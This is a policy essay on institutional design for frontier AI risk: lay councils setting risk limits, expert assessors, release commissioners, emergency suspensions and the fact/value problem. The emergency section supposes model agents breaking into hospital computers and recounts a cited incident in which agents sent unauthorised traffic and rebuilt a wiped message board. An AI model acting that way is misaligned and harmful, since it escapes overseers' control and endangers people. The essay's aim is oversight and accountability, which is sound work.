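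Any state could add a dissenting footnote to the annual report, but changing the text would take 27 of the 40 votes. Unlike at the IPCC, a single government could not hold up a sentence. Fourteen governments could block approval of the report, but they could not hide the findings, because the working groups would already have published their drafts.

Two of the proposal's rules would also suit a national body. At most three members of each working group could have ties to industry or campaign groups, which brings in up-to-date knowledge while limiting those members' share of the votes. The committee would aim for balance of region, gender and discipline across all the groups together, so it could appoint the best virologist to a group even if that person was European and the group already had enough Europeans.

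The line between facts and values is less clear. Morse and colleagues want the panel's work to be "objective and technocratic rather than political or value-laden". But under their proposal, one working group would agree on a definition of risk and suggest thresholds, which involves values, and 27 governments could rewrite a scientific finding. The UN chose a simpler arrangement, with no council of states above its panel.

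### One model, two answers

Many specialists accept that people outside AI companies should set the limits on risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should in principle use democratically legitimate processes to decide how much risk society will tolerate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds. Companies do not necessarily consult the public when they set their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 0% for consultation because it found no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable.

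In a hypothetical example, a lay-majority council bars companies from releasing any model that adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Specialists then examine a new model. Their central estimate of the added risk is 1 in 50,000 a year, but the evidence is thin, and their upper bound is 1 in 5,000. The model passes on the central estimate, which is a fifth of the limit, but fails on the upper bound, which is twice the limit.

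More testing might narrow the range, but it cannot show which figure to use. That choice depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to block a safe one, which is a value judgement. The council should make that judgement before the company knows which figure would let its model pass.

The council could also choose other rules. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the true risk exceeds the upper bound, and that the specialists' uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of high values.

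| Rule chosen in advance | Result for this model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The central estimate (median) must be below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | Pass |
| The average (mean) must be below 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 19,000 | Pass |
| The chance that the true risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 must be below 10% | About 12.5% | Fail |
| The upper bound must be below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Fail |

The mean would suit a council that cared only about expected deaths, but a stricter rule seems wiser for mass deaths. Koessler and colleagues suggest a wider margin of safety where harm is more serious and harder to reverse. An upper-bound rule also gives the company a reason to produce better evidence. If further tests brought the upper bound down to 1 in 12,000, the model would pass even if the central estimate stayed the same. But an assessor who wanted to block a model could do so by exaggerating the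 uncertainty.

The limit has no obvious right value. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite compares national limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Under British rules on transporting dangerous substances, an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and 1 in a million is acceptable. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels are 100,000 times stricter at both levels. Dutch nuclear regulators are especially averse to large accidents, so they require an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely.

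The council would also have to say whether its limit applied to each model or to all of them together. If companies released 30 models in a year, each exactly at the limit and with independent risks, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 1 in 330.

A fixed limit tempts people to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about each step towards a biological weapon, so that none of them can see how their answer affects the total. This makes deliberate manipulation harder, but it doesn't remove a bias that the assessors share. If five assessors each estimated the probability of one step 20% too low, the product of their estimates would be about a third of the correct figure.

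Because these estimates are so unreliable, a model that fails the test should not automatically be banned permanently. The officials who decide on releases could order more tests, require stronger safeguards or limit the model to vetted users, and then ask for a new estimate. If the model still failed, they could release it only with the council's consent and published reasons.

### Who does what

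The table sets out one way to divide the four tasks. The numbers are only a starting point.

| | Assessing evidence | Setting acceptable risk | Writing technical requirements | Deciding on releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits | 12 assessors, in seats that specify experience | A council of 15: nine lay people drawn by lot and six people from fields such as law, medicine and safety engineering | Five independent drafters | Three full-time commissioners: an AI tester, a safety regulator from another industry and a lay member |
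| Who appoints | An independent appointments committee | A lottery for the nine, the committee for the six | The committee | The government, with the legislature's consent |
| Terms | Four years, three seats ending each year | Three years, five seats ending each year | Until the document is finished | Six years, one seat ending every two years |
| Conflict rules | No paid work for AI companies during the term or for two years before and after | The same, plus disclosure of who funds any group in which a member is active | As for assessors | As for assessors, and no shares in AI companies |
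| Staff | Testers and statisticians | Its own researchers and facilitators | Engineers and editors | Lawyers and case officers |
| Access to confidential tests | Full, including raw records | Summaries for all, full access for two cleared lay members | Whatever the drafting requires | Full access for each case |
| Voting rule | None: private estimates, discussion, then revised estimates | Simple majority to tighten a limit, two-thirds to loosen one | Drafters decide after public comment | Two of three, and no release without a decision |
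| Published dissent | The full range of estimates, without names | Signed minority statements | Rejected comments, with reasons | Signed dissents |

The assessors give estimates instead of voting, so that the views of a knowledgeable minority still count. Each assessor's seat requires specific experience, to limit the appointer's choice. Company engineers can explain their tests to the assessors and comment on the drafters' work, but they cannot vote.

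The legislature would have 60 days to reject any limit the council set. This partly answers Lafont's objection that voters should not have to obey people they cannot remove. The legislature, the national academies and the civil service would each choose a third of the appointments committee, so no single politician could replace the assessors.

Requiring two-thirds of the council to loosen a limit favours caution, and so does blocking a release until the commissioners decide. A legislature more worried about losing the benefits of AI could reverse both rules, but it should do so openly when it creates the bodies.

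### An emergency

Suppose that at two o'clock on a Saturday morning, a released model's agents start breaking into hospital computers. The council cannot meet in time, but it could have set these limits a year earlier:

- One commissioner may suspend a model for up to 72 hours if an assessor states in writing that it is attacking outside systems or that a critical safeguard has failed.
- Two commissioners may extend the suspension to 14 days. After that it lapses unless the council renews it.
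- The commissioner must use the narrowest measure likely to work, such as cutting the agents' internet access.
- Services on an agreed list, such as emergency call centres, keep their access unless they are part of the danger.

That night, the assessor on duty would read the company's logs and sign a statement. The commissioner would order the agents offline but leave the ordinary chatbot running, and engineers would look for the cause. On Monday the commissioners would publish the order and decide whether to extend it. A citizens' assembly could later judge whether the commissioners had stayed within the limits.

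*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that stock exchanges similarly halt trading when prices move by an amount fixed beforehand, so nobody has to invent a rule during a panic. The paper's account of this year's incident at OpenAI also shows why suspicion should be enough for a short suspension. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of evaluations restarting, so 72 hours may be too short to confirm that a repair has worked.

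Almost 97% of the experts in the survey mentioned above thought an immediate halt was technically feasible. That is plausible while a company runs the model on its own computers. But if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, no commissioner can recall them. For those models, nearly all the protection has to come from the decision whether to release the weights.

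### Can anyone separate facts from values?

This arrangement depends on specialists being able to assess a risk without also deciding how much of it is acceptable. Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that they often cannot. Scientists always risk accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, and when either mistake would hurt people, they have to consider which would be worse. Douglas argues that they face this choice throughout a study as well as at the end.

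The evidence comes from research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists working at the paper industry's request could not agree, so they settled the classifications by majority vote. Treating every doubtful growth as harmless could have left the public unprotected, while treating every one as cancer could have imposed needless costs on industry. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

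Scientists also had to choose how to interpret the results at low doses. With only 50 rats at each dose, the study could not detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer. Some scientists assumed that dioxin was harmless below a certain dose, and others assumed that the risk shrank with the dose but never vanished. Countries that assumed a safe dose set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not.

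AI tests leave room for the same kind of judgement. Suppose that 100 novices attempt a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help, and that a success rate above 10% triggers stricter safeguards. Eight novices clearly succeed, and another six produce something that might have worked. The success rate is 8% without the doubtful cases and 14% with them. If the assessors report only one figure, they have decided whether the stricter safeguards apply, and the lay council may never learn that the result was in doubt.

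The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin thought that scientists should let the people who use their results weigh the consequences of error. Douglas replies that those people often never hear about the choices the scientists made. The overview *Inductive Risk* mentions a narrow reading of the inductive risk argument, in which it applies only to scientists who advise on policy and perhaps those who have to work fast. AI assessors would do both, so even the narrow reading applies to them.

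Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, extends the objection from individual scientists to institutions. In 1983 an influential American report called risk assessment purely technical, although its own background studies had found value judgements in it. Jasanoff argues that the resulting talk of pure science can conceal political changes. In 2003, for example, the White House budget office proposed to supervise the peer review of science behind major regulations. It presented the proposal as a way to improve quality, but the proposal would also have taken control from the agencies responsible.

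Jasanoff's comparison of three countries suggests that membership rules alone won't solve the problem:

- American committees stress professional standing, and opponents regularly accuse them of bias.
- British committees rely on the judgement of distinguished individuals, which failed badly over "mad cow" disease in the 1990s.
- German committees represent every recognised viewpoint, often in proportions set by law, but once appointed they leave little room for anyone else to intervene.

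In *(No?) Accounting for expertise*, Jasanoff (2003) argues that experts exercise delegated authority, so they should be open about their reasoning and deliberate properly. In an earlier study of American advisers, she found that participants were most satisfied when they could negotiate technical questions and values together. This favours a mixed board, although satisfied participants may still get the facts wrong.

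These arguments rule out any plan that treats the assessors' work as free of values, but they do not show that everyone should do every task. A microbiologist is still better than a bus driver at recognising a failed culture, even if both have a right to help decide how to count a doubtful one.

Three changes would make the design less vulnerable. The assessors should list every judgement that could turn a pass into a fail, and report the result both ways. The council should give general instructions in advance, such as to count doubtful cases as successes in tests for biological weapons but not in tests for minor fraud. Its two cleared lay members should join the assessors' meetings, but only after the assessors have recorded their estimates, to ask why they made particular choices. The lay members would give no estimates of their own.

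Whoever classifies the results should not know which novices used the model, where possible. Douglas supports such blinding but notes that it can fail. In rats given the two highest doses of dioxin, liver damage visible on the slides revealed that they had been dosed. A chatbot's style in a novice's notes might similarly reveal that the novice had used the model.

Some value judgements will still go unnoticed, because nobody can list every choice in a complex test. A second team that analysed the same raw records separately would reveal some of them. If its estimate was five times higher than the first team's, the council would at least know that the answer depended on who did the analysis.

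### Blame and delay

After a disaster, each body could blame another. The council could say that it only set the limit, the assessors that they only supplied a range, and the commissioners that they only applied the rule. Separate bodies may also become less careful because each expects the others to catch mistakes. Schuett and colleagues similarly worry that having an ethics board might lead a company's other teams to assess risks less thoroughly.

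Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording, before each important decision takes effect, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it. One named person would be responsible, in this design the chief commissioner, who would sign every release and could send a doubtful estimate back to the assessors. The names of junior staff who objected would stay confidential so that they could object safely.

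If the invented model later contributed to an attack, investigators could use the record to tell which failure, if any, had occurred. The company might have withheld a test, the assessors might have ignored a known route to a weapon, or the commissioners might have overridden a warning without giving reasons. Or everyone might have acted reasonably and the 1 in 50,000 chance came up. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to judge the decision as well as its outcome, because punishing every bad outcome teaches people to avoid hard cases, as when a surgeon keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients.

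Delay is harder to prevent. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an American AI regulator would have to revise its criteria often, although the law would probably require it to publish most new rules for comment first. Some rules might qualify for exemptions, such as those for emergencies. The slow procedure does less damage to a limit on deaths, because the limit does not go out of date when a new model appears. The tests go out of date much faster, so the drafters should put them in an annex that they can revise every few months.

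Assessors can also start before a model finishes training, but they may still fall behind. If companies produce a model every two months and the only team of assessors takes three months to check each one, six models will arrive in a year and the team will finish four. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing how long it takes to build a model and how long it takes to check one. The legislature could then see the queue growing and choose whether to pay for more assessors, make companies wait or accept shallower checks.

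### Who writes the options

Specialists can steer a lay council even when everything they tell it is true. Ter-Minassian reports that some members of France's citizens' convention on climate felt experts were steering their discussions, particularly when the experts' advice conflicted with the citizens' own priorities. An AI council would be more vulnerable to this steering because most of its members could not see the confidential tests.

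Even the choice of units could affect how members judge a risk. A 1 in 50,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people is the same as a 1 in 2,500 chance over 20 years, or an average of one death every 50 years. The last version sounds trivial and the second rather alarming, so members should see all three.

The list of options matters more, because if the assessors offer only immediate release or a six-month delay, the council may never consider releasing the model to vetted hospitals first. The council's own researchers should therefore prepare a separate list, and any three members should be able to add an option and have the assessors estimate its effects. For very uncertain questions, Ziosi and colleagues describe robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that tests each option against many possible futures. Nobody has established how well it works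 for frontier AI, but it would show members which options depend on the specialists' best guess being right.

Organisers could test how much the framing of options affects a newly drawn council's choices by splitting the council in half and giving both halves the same evidence, but options written by different teams. If the halves chose similar limits, members could have some confidence that the limit was their own. If the limits were very different, the council should hear from both teams and deliberate again before setting one.
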